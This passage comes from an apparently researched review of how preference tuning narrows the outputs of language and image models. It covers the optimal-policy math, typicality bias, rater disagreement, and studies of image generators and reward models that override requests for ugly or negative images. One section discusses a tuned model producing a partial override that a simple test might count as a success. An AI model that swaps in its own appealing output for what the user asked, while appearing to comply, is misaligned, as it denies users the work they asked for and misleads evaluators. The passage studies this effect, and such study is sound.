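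The branching factor also falls as an answer gets longer, in both base and tuned models, because each sentence limits what can sensibly follow. When Yang replaced the opening of an answer with random tokens, the factor jumped, then fell again as the model continued. Coherent writing therefore involves some narrowing, and a fair comparison has to use the same point in each answer. Since tuning has a strong effect at the opening, it may determine the main idea of an answer early on. That would fit the Olmo 3 stories, whose sentences varied but whose content was similar.

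Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2025), in *Alignment Reduces Conceptual Diversity of Language Models*, tested whether a model can stand in for a population of different people. They simulated individuals by changing the prompt or the temperature in ten open models, then compared them with people on two tasks. In one, people had chosen which of 88 colours they associated with a word such as "chalk" or "obligation". Each person answered twice, which made it possible to tell differences between people from inconsistency within a person. In the other, people had judged which of two animals or politicians was more similar to a third. Models tuned on human or AI preferences were usually at least as uniform as their untuned counterparts, except for Gemma models when temperature was varied. No untuned model came near the human range on the colour task, and only a few reached it on the similarity task.

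### More good answers in total

Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, object that variety among useless answers is worth nothing. They propose counting only the answers that are both good and different:

D = (number of distinct valid answers) / (number of answers sampled)

In one study, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 models at various stages of tuning generated 32 programs per prompt for 108 open-ended programming tasks. A program counted as valid if it ran without error and returned something on every test input. Two programs counted as the same if their outputs matched on every test input.

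Preference-tuned models were much less varied than base models by ordinary embedding measures. But when Shypula and colleagues took validity into account, preference-tuned models scored higher than both base models and models with only supervised fine-tuning. To see how both can be true, suppose a base model writes 32 programs, of which 8 work and all 8 are different, so D is 8/32. A tuned model also writes 32 programs, of which 28 work, but only 14 of those are different, so D is 14/32. A user who keeps every distinct working program gets more from the tuned model, even though half of its working programs are duplicates.

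In their results, preference-tuned models produced more repetitive output than models with only supervised fine-tuning when only valid programs were counted. This agrees with what Karouzos and colleagues found for correct answers, so the two studies differ more in which quantity they call diversity than in what they found.

The same approach is harder to defend for stories, because a language model's taste in fiction is not a neutral standard of quality in the way that a working program is. Shypula and colleagues had GPT-4.1 mini rate the quality of each story and the similarity of each pair, then multiplied the two quality scores by the dissimilarity. Two stories that each score 0.9 for quality, with a dissimilarity of 0.3, get 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.243. Two stories that each score 0.4, with twice the dissimilarity, get 0.096. Preference-tuned models scored higher than base models on this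 combined measure, but before the adjustment for quality, the judge rated the tuned models' stories as far more alike. How useful the combined score is to someone who wants strange writing depends heavily on whether the judge can recognise a strange story as a good one.

### Too varied as well as too uniform

Comparing a tuned model with its base model assumes that the base model's variety is the right amount. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, used human answers as the standard. They measured the probability that two answers to the same prompt match, then divided the model's probability by the human one. If people split evenly on a yes-or-no question, two people's answers match half the time. Two answers from a model that says yes 80% of the time match with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, so the ratio is 0.68/0.5 = 1.36. A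 ratio above 1 means the model's answers are too uniform, and a ratio below 1 means they are too varied.

Four small instruction-tuned models from the Gemma and Qwen families gave answers that were sometimes less varied than people's and sometimes more varied. On three social surveys, three of the four models had typical ratios between 1.6 and 2.9, a clear narrowing. On programming problems, where the team measured how similar two programs were in structure, the ratios ran from 0.74 to 1.64, so at least one model's programs were more varied than people's. After supervised fine-tuning on enough human answers, the typical ratio moved towards 1 from either side.

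Skobelev and colleagues also show mathematically why supervised fine-tuning has no built-in direction. Both random and consistent errors in a model's probabilities tend to make its answers coincide more often. But if the errors take probability away from the answers people give most, they make coincidences rarer, and this effect can be the stronger one. As the model gets closer to the distribution of its training data, the gap has to shrink:

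| C(p) − C(q) | ≤ √KL( p ‖ q )

where C is the chance that two answers coincide, p is the human distribution and q is the model's. The study doesn't test preference tuning, and its starting models had already been through post-training. It does count against the idea that imitating examples narrows a model by itself. What matters is whose answers the model imitates and how many of them it sees.

### The share that belongs to preference tuning

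In Olmo 3, DPO accounted for 4 of the 62 percentage points of the base model's diversity lost in the Think line, and 23 of the 66 lost in the Instruct line. On stories, it accounted for 6 points in Think and 9 in Instruct, out of a total of 63. Its share was larger in the games, at about 40% to 70% of the drop up to that stage across both model sizes, and in Zephyr, at 2.5 of 4 points. So preference tuning usually makes answers more alike, but its share of the lost diversity ranges from slight to more than half, and is small for open-ended writing in the most detailed study.

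These shares come from one model family, Olmo 3, at one size, and they depend on the order of the training stages. Supervised fine-tuning comes first, so any variety that either stage would have removed is counted as its effect. No line of Olmo 3 received DPO without supervised fine-tuning before it. The Think and Instruct lines differ in both training data and starting point, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of either. The base model's variety is also an unreliable baseline, because some of it consists of rambling and error, and researchers can subtract that part only on tasks with checkable answers.

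A GPT model, rather than a person, judged some of the preference pairs that the Instruct line learned from. Embedding distances can also miss narrowing that a reader would notice. *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse* reports that stories' emotional arcs and openings became less varied even under methods designed to preserve diversity. Its preliminary diagnosis is that training amplified preferences hidden in the reward.

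Supervised fine-tuning can also pass on the effects of preference tuning. The Think line learned from QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, and the Instruct line partly from GPT-4, all of which had already been through post-training. A model that imitates their answers copies any narrowing those models had undergone, and a stage-by-stage comparison then attributes the loss to supervised fine-tuning. The same uncertainty applied to text-davinci-002 in 2022. To resolve it, researchers would need to take two copies of a base model, fine-tune one on answers by people and the other on answers by tuned models to the same prompts, then apply the same preference tuning to both.

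## Why tuning to pooled preferences favours typical outputs

The objective used in preference tuning helps explain why answers usually become more alike. Its exact solution gives how often a perfectly trained model would produce each answer. That solution can concentrate on a few answers because raters like familiar things, because raters disagree, or because the model already produced some answers more often before tuning.

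### The best possible policy

For a single prompt, the reward minus the KL penalty is

J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) ln[ π(y) / π_ref(y) ]

Moving the reward inside the logarithm gives

J(π) = −β Σ π(y) ln[ π(y) / ( π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) ) ]

The terms π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) don't add up to one, so they aren't probabilities yet. Dividing each by their total, Z, turns them into a distribution:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

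The objective then becomes

J(π) = β ln Z − β · KL( π ‖ π* )

The first term does not depend on the model. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the optimal policy. *Noise-Space Reward Alignment for Few-Step Generative Models* (2026) gives this proof, and *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) uses the same identity for reinforcement learning in post-training. DPO has the same optimum because Rafailov and colleagues derived it from the same objective.

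Nobody can add up Z over every possible text, but it cancels when comparing two answers:

π*(A) / π*(B) = [ π_ref(A) / π_ref(B) ] × exp( ( r(A) − r(B) ) / β )

Tuning therefore multiplies the reference model's odds by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward gap. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) gives the usual range of β as 0.01 to 0.1. At β = 0.1, a reward gap of 0.1 multiplies the odds by 2.7, a gap of 0.5 by about 150, and a gap of 1 by about 22,000. These figures also depend on the scale of the reward, since doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β.

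### A taste for the familiar

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, trace the loss of variety to the raters. Psychologists have long found that people tend to like things more after repeated exposure, and that they judge text that is easy to process as truer and better. Zhang and colleagues infer that raters have a typicality bias, so that they favour the more conventional of two equally good answers. They use the probability that a base model gives an answer as a measure of how typical it is, and write the reward as

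r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α ln π_ref(y | x)

where r_true is how well the answer does its job and α is the strength of the bias. (They also include a noise term, but it depends only on the prompt and cancels out.) Putting this reward into the formula for π* gives

π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x)^γ · exp( r_true(x, y) / β ), with γ = 1 + α/β

The KL penalty can be split into two parts, each with weight β. One rewards the model for spreading its probability widely, and the other rewards it for choosing answers that are likely under the reference model. With no other reward, the two balance exactly at the reference distribution. Typicality bias adds α to the weight of the second part only, raising it to β + α. The ratio of the second weight to the first, (β + α)/β, is γ.

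Suppose a model produces three equally good coffee jokes with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. With α = 0.57 and β = 0.1, γ is 6.7. Raising each probability to the power 6.7 and rescaling gives about 96.6%, 3.2% and 0.2%, so the model now almost always produces the first joke, even though the other two are just as good.

The value 0.57 comes from a test on HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. Zhang and colleagues took 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, and found that people tended to give the higher helpfulness rating to the answer to which a base model assigned a higher probability. The estimate of α was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 with GLM 4.5. An increase of one standard deviation in typicality raised the odds of being rated more helpful by a factor of 1.42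 to 1.47. On all 28,283 pairs, with a statistical adjustment for correctness, α was 0.46 and 0.49.

Answers matched on correctness can still differ in quality. If one of two correct answers is clearer or better organised, a base model may well assign it a higher probability, and a rater would be right to prefer it. The estimated α would then partly reflect real differences in quality. Zhang and colleagues also looked at four other preference datasets, without controlling for correctness. The preferred answer was the more probable one between 51.6% and 61.7% of the time, depending on the dataset and the base model. GPT-4 made the judgements in one of these datasets, so it is weak evidence about human psychology. The effect was weakest, at 51.6% to 56.4%, on summaries that people had judged.

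Plugging the fitted α into the joke example is only illustrative, because Zhang and colleagues estimated α from the average log-probability per token, while γ applies to the probability of the whole answer. The two are the same only for one-token answers. If each joke is 20 tokens long, the same α gives γ ≈ 1.29, and the three jokes end up with probabilities of about 55%, 28% and 17%, close to their starting values.

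The bias can still matter for long answers, because it can favour every wording of an idea at once. Suppose the reference model uses two ideas equally often, but every answer built on the first is one standard deviation more typical per token. (The second can be equally common if there are more ways to phrase it.) Raters then favour the first by odds of 1.42 to 1. Tuning to the optimum at β = 0.1 raises these odds to the tenth power, or about 33 to 1, so the even split between the ideas becomes 97 to 3.

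Collecting more comparisons wouldn't remove the bias, because it would only measure the same taste more precisely. Skobelev and colleagues point out that even a perfectly estimated reward would still contain it. Reward models may also come to favour familiar text in another way. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tests whether they favour text to which particular language models assign unusually high probability, and suggests that they may pick up the style of models such as Llama, Qwen and Gemma, whose answers are common in preference datasets. This bias towards familiar machine writing could arise even if the raters had no typicality bias.

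### Raters who disagree

Pooled preferences can narrow a model's answers even if no rater cares about typicality. Suppose 60% of raters prefer a rhymed poem and 40% prefer an unrhymed one. Under the Bradley-Terry model, this split corresponds to a reward gap of ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.405. With a KL penalty weight of β = 0.1, optimal tuning multiplies the odds of a rhymed poem by exp(0.405/0.1), or about 58. If the reference model writes each kind equally often, the tuned model writes rhymed poems 98% of the time.

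The table gives the same calculation for other splits, always starting from even odds in the reference model.

| Raters who prefer A | Reward gap | Share of A at β = 1 | At β = 0.1 | At β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 0.040 | 51% | 60% | 98% |
| 55% | 0.201 | 55% | 88% | over 99.9999% |
| 60% | 0.405 | 60% | 98% | over 99.9999% |
| 80% | 1.386 | 80% | 99.9999% | over 99.9999% |

Slocum and colleagues express the pattern as π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · p^(1/β), where p is the share of raters who prefer the answer. Usual values of β therefore raise this share to the tenth or hundredth power. In their example, people split 55%, 20%, 15% and 10% on a multiple-choice question about how best to reduce income inequality. With β = 0.1 and equal starting probabilities, the most popular option would get more than 99.99% of the probability.

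Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, call the extreme case preference collapse. They show that the optimum matches the raters' preferences if β is 1 and the reference model gives equal probability to every valid answer, which no real language model does. Even with a perfect reward model, if 60% of raters prefer B but the reference model gives A nine times the probability of B, the optimum at β = 1 still gives A 86% of the time. Such uneven starting odds seem to be common. When Xiao and colleagues sampled pairs of answers from Llama-2-7B, the reference model usually gave nearly all the probability to one of the two, while the reward model's preferences were much more even. They suspect that differences in length are partly responsible, since longer texts are almost always less probable.

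The reward model doesn't record who preferred what, so a 60/40 split looks the same whether everyone is slightly undecided or two groups have firm and opposite tastes. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) proves a lower bound on how badly a model tuned to a single reward serves a group of raters. The bound rises as the group's tastes become more distinctive and as its share of the raters falls. In an experiment with film reviews, the majority wanted positive text and didn't care about length, while the minority wanted concise text and didn't care about sentiment. A short, positive review would have satisfied everyone, but the tuned model wrote very positive text without making it concise.

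Pooling doesn't always follow the majority, either. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that with unlimited comparisons and no restrictions on the reward, the Bradley-Terry method ranks answers by their Borda score. An answer's Borda score is the chance that a randomly chosen rater prefers it to a randomly chosen alternative. This score rewards answers that few people mind, and they relay the classic criticism that it can favour bland answers over distinctive ones that people love or hate.

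Suppose 55% of raters rank a daring poem first, a safe one second and a dull one third, while the other 45% rank them safe, dull, daring. The daring poem beats each of the others 55% of the time, so its average win rate is 55%. The safe poem beats the daring one only 45% of the time, but everyone prefers it to the dull one, so its average is 72.5%. The reward model therefore gives the safe poem the highest reward, even though most raters prefer the daring one. Without the dull poem in the comparisons, the daring poem would come first. Halpern and colleagues note that many developers reduce each comparison to a majority vote before training, which would also put the daring poem first here. The reward thus depends on the counting method and the other answers in the comparison, as well as on what people like.

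Amplifying the majority is sometimes what a developer wants. If 60% of raters pick the correct proof and 40% make a mistake, a model that gives the correct proof 98% of the time is better than one that errs as often as the raters. Slocum and colleagues make this point about a dataset in which raters disagreed on 37% of comparisons, with much of the disagreement probably noise. But tuning amplifies the majority in the same way when raters disagree because their tastes differ.

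### A target that is already narrow

*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) argues that a better algorithm or a longer training run often won't restore the missing answers, because π* itself is concentrated. The repetition can therefore occur even when training succeeds in reaching π*.

Researchers have identified two causes. The first is a weak penalty for departing from the reference model, which makes tiny differences in reward decisive. When the penalty's weight, β, is 0.001, which they describe as commonly used, a reward gap of 0.1 multiplies the odds of the higher-reward answer by e¹⁰⁰, or more than 10⁴³. The second is that when two answers have the same reward, the optimum keeps the reference model's odds between them. If the reference model gives one correct answer 95% of the time and an equally correct one 5% of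 the time, the optimum keeps that ratio of 19 to 1. Weakening the penalty doesn't help, because equal rewards multiply the odds by 1 whatever the value of β.

An uncommon answer can draw level with a common one only if it earns a higher reward. From the formula for the odds, A and B are equally likely when

r(B) − r(A) = β [ ln π_ref(A) − ln π_ref(B) ]

If output A is 19 times as likely as output B under the reference model, B needs an extra reward of 0.29 at β = 0.1 to become equally likely after tuning. That reward would have to come from pooled judgements of quality, and there is no reason to expect those to favour an output for being rare. GX-Chen and colleagues propose adding the extra reward artificially.

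They tested the equal-reward case by training a small Qwen model to output either 1 or 2, with the same reward for both. Under ordinary training with a range of penalties, all but one run ended up giving a single answer. Most settled on 1, which the model had favoured from the start. The formula doesn't explain this much collapse, since at the optimum the two answers should have kept their original odds. In particular, a run that settles on 2 has moved away from the optimum.

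Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, offer an explanation based on how training proceeds. A model in training gets more practice at answers it already gives often, so those answers also receive larger updates. Without a penalty, and in an idealised version of training, the odds change at the rate

d/dt ln( pᵢ / pⱼ ) = pᵢ aᵢ − pⱼ aⱼ

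where p is an answer's current probability and a is how far its reward exceeds the current average. Suppose two correct answers have probabilities of 50% and 30%, and the remaining 20% of answers are wrong. With rewards of 1 for correct and 0 for wrong, the average reward is 0.8 and both correct answers are 0.2 above it. The first gets a push of 0.10 and the second a push of 0.06, so the first pulls further ahead although they are equally good.

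Sinha and colleagues describe collapse under this objective as unavoidable, but their equation implies that it happens only if some answers earn less reward than others. If every answer had the same reward, none would be above average and the odds would not move. The effect also weakens as the model stops giving worse answers. Sinha and colleagues accept that a carefully tuned KL penalty opposes the effect. Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville (2026) found in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* that, in a toy problem with two equally rewarded regions, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm covered both whenever it included a penalty. Self-distillation, in which a model learns from its own predictions after seeing a correct answer, settled on one region at every penalty strength they tried. A better training method could therefore reduce part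 of the narrowing, but no method can make a concentrated target varied.

### From similar answers to overridden requests

All of this concerns prompts with many acceptable answers. None of these papers models an override, but a simple extension of the same formula can. The division of the reward below is an assumption made for illustration, and the numbers are invented. Suppose the reward is the sum of two parts:

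r(x, y) = m(x, y) + a(y)

Here m is how well the output matches the request and a is its general appeal, meaning how much people would like it whatever the prompt had been. For a typical output t and an output u that does what the user asked,

r(t) − r(u) = [ a(t) − a(u) ] − [ m(u) − m(t) ]

Tuning makes the typical output more likely whenever its greater appeal outweighs its poorer match to the request. For example, suppose the reference model complies with the request for a blurred, badly lit photograph 80% of the time.

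| Output | Match | Appeal | Reward | Share before tuning | Share after, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blurred and badly lit | 2.0 | 0.4 | 2.4 | 80% | 35% |
| Sharp, in golden light | 0.5 | 2.1 | 2.6 | 20% | 65% |

The sharp picture scores 1.7 higher on appeal and 1.5 lower on match, so its total reward is 0.2 higher. With a gap that small, only 55% of raters would choose the sharp picture, but the gap is enough to make a model that usually complied with the request fail to comply most of the time.

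The exponential amplifies a small advantage for the blurred picture just as strongly. If raters care a little more about the request, so that the blurred picture scores 2.5 for match, it wins 57% of comparisons and the tuned model produces it 99% of the time. Preference tuning can therefore make a model much better at following unusual requests if raters give the request enough weight. If the reward model receives only the picture, however, m is the same for every output, so the blurred picture gets no advantage from matching the request.

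An override can also be partial. A third picture, softly blurred and prettily lit, might score 1.6 for match and 1.2 for appeal. Its total of 2.8 would beat both of the others. If the reference model's shares were 72% blurred, 18% sharp and 10% soft, the tuned model would produce the soft version about 73% of the time. The user would get something that resembles the request with most of the ugliness removed, and a test that only checks for blur might count it as a success.

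Zhang and colleagues measure typicality by the probability of an answer given the prompt. When the prompt asks for a blurred photograph, a blurred photograph is the typical answer, so typicality bias as they define it would favour doing as the user asked. The bias therefore doesn't by itself predict that a model will override unusual requests. For that to happen, raters or a reward model must prefer what is typical or attractive in general, even after taking the prompt into account.

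### Small probabilities and untested assumptions

Because exp(r/β) is always positive, π* gives some probability to every answer that the reference model could produce. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) presents this as a proof that the KL penalty prevents mode collapse. The penalty does prevent collapse to a single possible answer, but a user may not notice the difference. With the 60/40 split at β = 0.1, someone who wanted an unrhymed poem and didn't say so would need about 40 attempts for an even chance of getting one. At β = 0.01, the probability on each attempt is below one in 10¹⁷. Sampling settings that discard improbable tokens can also reduce a small probability to exactly zero.

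The reply is stronger when the user can change the prompt, because the odds in the formula apply to one prompt at a time. An answer that is rare for "write a poem" may be common for "write a poem that doesn't rhyme". Zhang and colleagues' prompting method also relies on this.

Experiments are needed to show how closely real models follow the formula. The formula describes the end of training, but, as Nicolicioiu and colleagues note, developers rarely train models that far, and some leave out the explicit penalty altogether. It also takes the reference model as given, so it can't account for variety lost in supervised fine-tuning. For overrides, the main unknown is how much weight real reward models give to the request when it conflicts with general appeal. Ordinary prompts reveal little about this, because the output that best matches the request is usually also one that people like.

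## Requests for unconventional images

When a request conflicts with general appeal, the result of preference tuning depends on how much weight the reward model gives to each. Image generators are well suited to measuring this, because a dark, blurred picture is easy to describe and recognise. Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Universal Aesthetic Alignment Narrows Artistic Expression*, asked generators for pictures that most people would call bad, and some tuned models kept returning attractive ones. Several reward models also scored the attractive picture higher when the prompt asked for the unattractive one. But some tuned generators and some reward models did well on the same tests, which helps to narrow down the cause.

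### Asking for bad pictures

Guo and colleagues took 300 captions from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with descriptions. For each caption, they drew two to four traits at random from a list of 12, such as lighting, colour and detail. The list came from VisionReward, a dataset whose rating guidelines describe what a bad picture looks like for each trait. A language model then rewrote the caption to ask for the bad version of the chosen traits. One rewritten prompt specified poor lighting, no shadows and heavy noise.

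Each generator made one picture from the plain caption and one from the rewritten caption. A judge model then chose the picture that better fitted the rewritten caption, and the generator succeeded if the second picture won, even narrowly. The team checked the judge against people and got a kappa of 0.80, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. To measure conventional appeal, the team also used HPSv3, a reward model for images, to score each picture against the plain caption.

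| Model | Description | Success rate | HPSv3 score of the "bad" pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flux Dev | Open model from Black Forest Labs | 56.0% | 9.1 |
| DanceFlux | Flux Dev, heavily preference-tuned | 36.3% | 12.8 |
| PrefFlux | Flux Dev, preference-tuned another way | 59.7% | 10.2 |
| Flux Krea | Same family, tuned to one team's taste | 78.3% | 7.7 |
| SDXL | Open model from Stability AI | 71.7% | 4.4 |
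| Playground | Treated as SDXL's preference-tuned counterpart | 58.0% | 7.1 |
| SD3.5M | Later open model from Stability AI | 70.7% | 6.5 |
| SD3.5M-GenEval | SD3.5M, tuned to follow instructions | 72.3% | 6.6 |
| SD3.5M-PickScore | SD3.5M, preference-tuned | 68.7% | 10.7 |
| Nano Banana | Google's commercial model | 99.0% | 2.7 |

In about 64% of cases, DanceFlux's attempt at a bad picture was no closer to the request than its ordinary picture. Overall, its attempts at bad pictures averaged 12.8 on HPSv3, which measures conventional appeal, higher than the 12.1 average for Nano Banana's ordinary pictures of the same scenes.

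Tuning accounts for only part of that 64%, because Flux Dev already failed 44% of the time. Flux Dev is also not an untouched base model. Guo and colleagues note that Flux Krea started from an earlier, unaligned "raw" version, which they did not test. The gap is much smaller on a score based on BLIP, a model trained to match pictures with text. The Flux models rank in a similar order on that score, with 0.81 for DanceFlux and 0.89 for Flux Dev.

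Of the five preference-tuned models, DanceFlux and Playground had clearly lower success rates than their counterparts. PrefFlux did slightly better than Flux Dev, and Flux Krea did much better. The difference between SD3.5M and its PickScore version could easily be due to chance (p = 0.57). Even so, the PickScore version's bad pictures were far more conventional than SD3.5M's (10.7 against 6.5). The success rate doesn't capture this because it compares each model's pictures only with that model's own ordinary ones. A model whose ordinary pictures have become glossier can therefore succeed with a partial override, by making a picture only slightly less glossy.

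To see whether the tuned models merely lacked a good starting point, the team gave two of them the unusual prompt with a Nano Banana picture that already showed what the user wanted, and asked for a new version. Both models made the picture more conventional, and its HPSv3 score rose by 3.1 points with DanceFlux and by 2.2 with Flux Krea.

The prompts limit how far these results apply to real users, because they combine random faults with random scenes, whereas a photographer who wants blur usually has a reason for it and a picture in mind. Some prompts also say what should be absent, which image generators handle badly for reasons that have little to do with taste. Guo and Du (2025), in *VSF*, explain that a prompt for a scientist who is not wearing glasses will often produce one with glasses, sometimes more often than a prompt that doesn't mention glasses. They built a set of 200 harder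 cases, such as a bike without wheels. Almost every bike in the training pictures has wheels, so a generator could fail at this even without preference tuning. Comparing tuned and untuned models from the same family partly guards against this problem, because both are given the same prompts.

### Angry faces and toxic positivity

Emotion is a cleaner test than a mixture of random faults. Guo and colleagues asked for faces with a particular emotion, mentioning it only once in an otherwise neutral prompt, and used BLIP to score how well each face matched.

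| Emotion requested | Flux Dev | DanceFlux | PrefFlux | Flux Krea | Nano Banana |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angry | 0.51 | 0.27 | 0.49 | 0.65 | 0.84 |
| Fearful | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.63 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| Sad | 0.48 | 0.36 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| Happy | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

DanceFlux was worse than Flux Dev at drawing all three negative emotions but better at drawing happiness, so it hadn't lost the ability to draw expressions in general. When asked for a negative emotion, it usually drew a neutral or cheerful face. Guo and colleagues call this toxic positivity, meaning a constant emphasis on happiness that makes ordinary sadness or anger seem abnormal. PrefFlux doesn't show this pattern, so preference tuning doesn't always cause it.

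The team also tested whether reward models share this bias. They generated happy faces with Nano Banana, then used the same model to edit each one into an angry, fearful or sad version, trying to leave everything else unchanged. When the prompt specified anger, HPSv3 scored the angry face above the happy one only 19% of the time. It scored the correct face higher in 32% of cases for fear and 44% for sadness. All three rates are below the 50% expected from guessing. For anger, fear and sadness respectively, its predecessor HPSv2 was correct 70%, 64% and 88% of the time, and BLIP 96%, 79% and 95%.

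A similar pattern seemed to appear in pictures of social criticism, though the evidence is only anecdotal. For a prompt about the horror of war, DanceFlux produced a clean scene with a rather warm mood. HPSv3 scored it 15.0 against the anti-war prompt, higher than the harsher pictures from Nano Banana (11.9) and Flux Dev (11.7). Guo and colleagues decided that nobody could objectively score how critical a picture is, so they published a large uncurated set for readers to judge. They describe the softening as a kind of censorship but accept that the developers probably didn't intend it.

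### How reward models treat the request

Because a generator learns from its reward model's choices, Guo and colleagues showed each reward model the unusual prompt with the ordinary and unusual pictures. They counted how often it gave the higher score to the picture that the judge had found the better fit. In one example, the prompt asked for a dim and noisy picture, and HPSv3 gave the ordinary picture 11.56 and the fitting one 0.17. Under the Bradley-Terry model, that gap would mean that about 88,000 people prefer the ordinary picture for every one who prefers the fitting one.

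The last column of this table comes from Ma, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *HPSv3*, who list where each preference dataset's judgements came from.

| Scorer | Chose the fitting picture | Source of its preference data |
|---|---|---|
| HPSv3 | 38.1% | About two thirds annotators, one third users |
| HPSv2.1 | 56.5% | Annotators |
| MPS | 70.6% | Annotators |
| ImageReward | 76.2% | Annotators |
| HPS | 83.5% | Users |
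| PickScore | 85.1% | Users |
| GPT-5-Chat | 85.3% | General chatbot |
| CLIP | 91.3% | None, trained to match pictures and text |
| BLIP | 96.5% | None, trained to match pictures and text |

Many reward models are built on CLIP or BLIP, which do this task well. Guo and colleagues conclude that the prompts are not too hard to understand and that training on preferences causes the failure. This is plausible for the reward models built on CLIP or BLIP, all of which did worse than the original models. It is less certain for HPSv3, which was built on Qwen2-VL, a different kind of model that the test didn't include.

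The failure also varies widely among reward models. PickScore and the first HPS did about as well as GPT-5-Chat, so a reward model can learn people's preferences and still usually recognise an unusual request. These two learned from choices made by users of image generators, while the four lower-scoring models learned mainly from annotators. Unlike the users who wrote the prompts, annotators can misjudge what a prompt meant, as InstructGPT's labelers could.

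This comparison covers only six reward models, which differ in many other ways. The pattern is less clear on a second measure, the area under the ROC curve, where guessing scores 0.5. PickScore and ImageReward both score 0.71, and the first HPS scores 0.65. CLIP scores 0.81, so even the better reward models lost some of the ability to match pictures to prompts.

The reward models' results are consistent with those of the generators. SD3.5M-PickScore, which was tuned on one of the better reward models, had no significant drop in success. DanceFlux was tuned with DanceGRPO, a method often used with HPSv2.1, which did barely better than guessing. This pattern would be expected if overrides depend on how the reward model weighs matching the request against visual appeal, but two generators, especially from different families, are too few to establish that.

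### How HPSv3's data lost its dissenters

Several steps that Ma and colleagues took to make their data reliable also removed disagreement. They first had 20 professional artists judge 600 pairs of pictures. Prospective annotators then had to agree with the artists on at least 16 of 20 of these pairs. The annotation guidelines listed detail, artistry and aesthetics as things to consider, and included the instruction "do not only consider the text and image correlation".

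Between 9 and 19 people judged each pair, and Ma and colleagues trained HPSv3 only on pairs where confidence in the result was above 95%. This confidence can be higher than the share of people who agreed. In one of their examples, eight of nine people agreed and the confidence was 0.98. The threshold still removes most pairs on which tastes differ.

Suppose a pair of pictures passes the filter if at least eight of nine annotators agree, and 60% of all potential annotators prefer picture A. The pair has only about a 7% chance of passing, and when it does, A wins 95% of the time. The filter therefore discards most evidence of a 60/40 split and makes what remains look like a 95/5 split. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the reward gap grows from 0.4 to 2.9 before anyone tunes a generator. Someone who likes murky photographs has almost no influence on the result, even if a large minority shares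 that taste.

Ma and colleagues also trained HPSv3 on real photographs as examples of high quality. They collected about 5 million, scored them with an automatic aesthetic predictor, and kept the top 10% in each category, leaving 57,759. They had retrained the predictor because a popular open one strongly favored oil paintings. A deliberately blurred photograph would have had to score well on the new predictor to be included.

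Guo and colleagues criticise the entry test and the filter for discarding the disagreement that would reveal unconventional tastes. They also object that 89% of the annotators were between 18 and 40, but this objection is weaker because they give no evidence that older people like ugly pictures more than younger people do.

The filter can't be the whole explanation, because it applied to about 652,000 of the 1.52 million pairs in the training set. Most of the rest came from older datasets and from the choices of Midjourney users. Nobody has trained HPSv3 with and without the filter and compared the two versions on unusual prompts, so the filter's effect on the 38% figure is unknown.

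Another of Ma and colleagues' results suggests a different cause. CLIP, which scores only how well a picture fits its prompt, predicted the preferred picture in their test set 48.6% of the time, slightly worse than chance. This is probably because modern generators fit ordinary prompts about equally well, so people choose between their pictures on looks. Training on such pairs does little to teach a reward model how to score pictures when the prompt asks for something ugly. More dissenting annotators wouldn't fix this unless they also judged pictures made from unusual prompts.

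### Paintings and photographs with low scores

Guo and colleagues also had reward models score existing art, using factual captions written by a language model. HPSv3 gave Edvard Munch's *The Scream* 5.23, while Nano Banana's ordinary pictures averaged 12.1 with a standard deviation of 3.0. Some reward models scored about 10,000 artworks from LAPIS, a dataset for research on personal taste, lower on average than pictures by early generators such as Stable Diffusion 1.4. Guo's poster also shows photographs with deliberate effects, such as a painterly blur and ghostly horses, that scored far below zero.

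These low scores are weaker evidence than the paired tests. Bradley-Terry training fits only the gaps between scores, so a reward model could add ten points to every picture for one caption and predict people's choices just as well. The score of *The Scream* on its own caption therefore can't be safely compared with another picture's score on a different caption. Guo and colleagues reply that low scores would discourage generators from producing such styles, whatever caused the scores. But training also compares a generator's pictures only with its other pictures for the same prompt, so the generator would learn to avoid an expressionist painting only if a more polished picture scored higher when the prompt asked for expressionism.

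A workshop paper, *We Built a Salon, We Called It Alignment* (2026), imagines a reward model trained on Parisian taste in the 1860s, which would have given Manet's *Olympia* a below-average score. That score would have been right about taste at the time but, in the paper's words, "wrong about history". The paper argues that a system fitted to current taste suppresses the kind of work that people at first reject and later admire. The thought experiment shows that present approval is an imperfect guide to lasting value, but it gives no way to tell the next *Olympia* from the far larger number of rejected pictures that nobody came to admire.

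### Flux Krea and averaged taste

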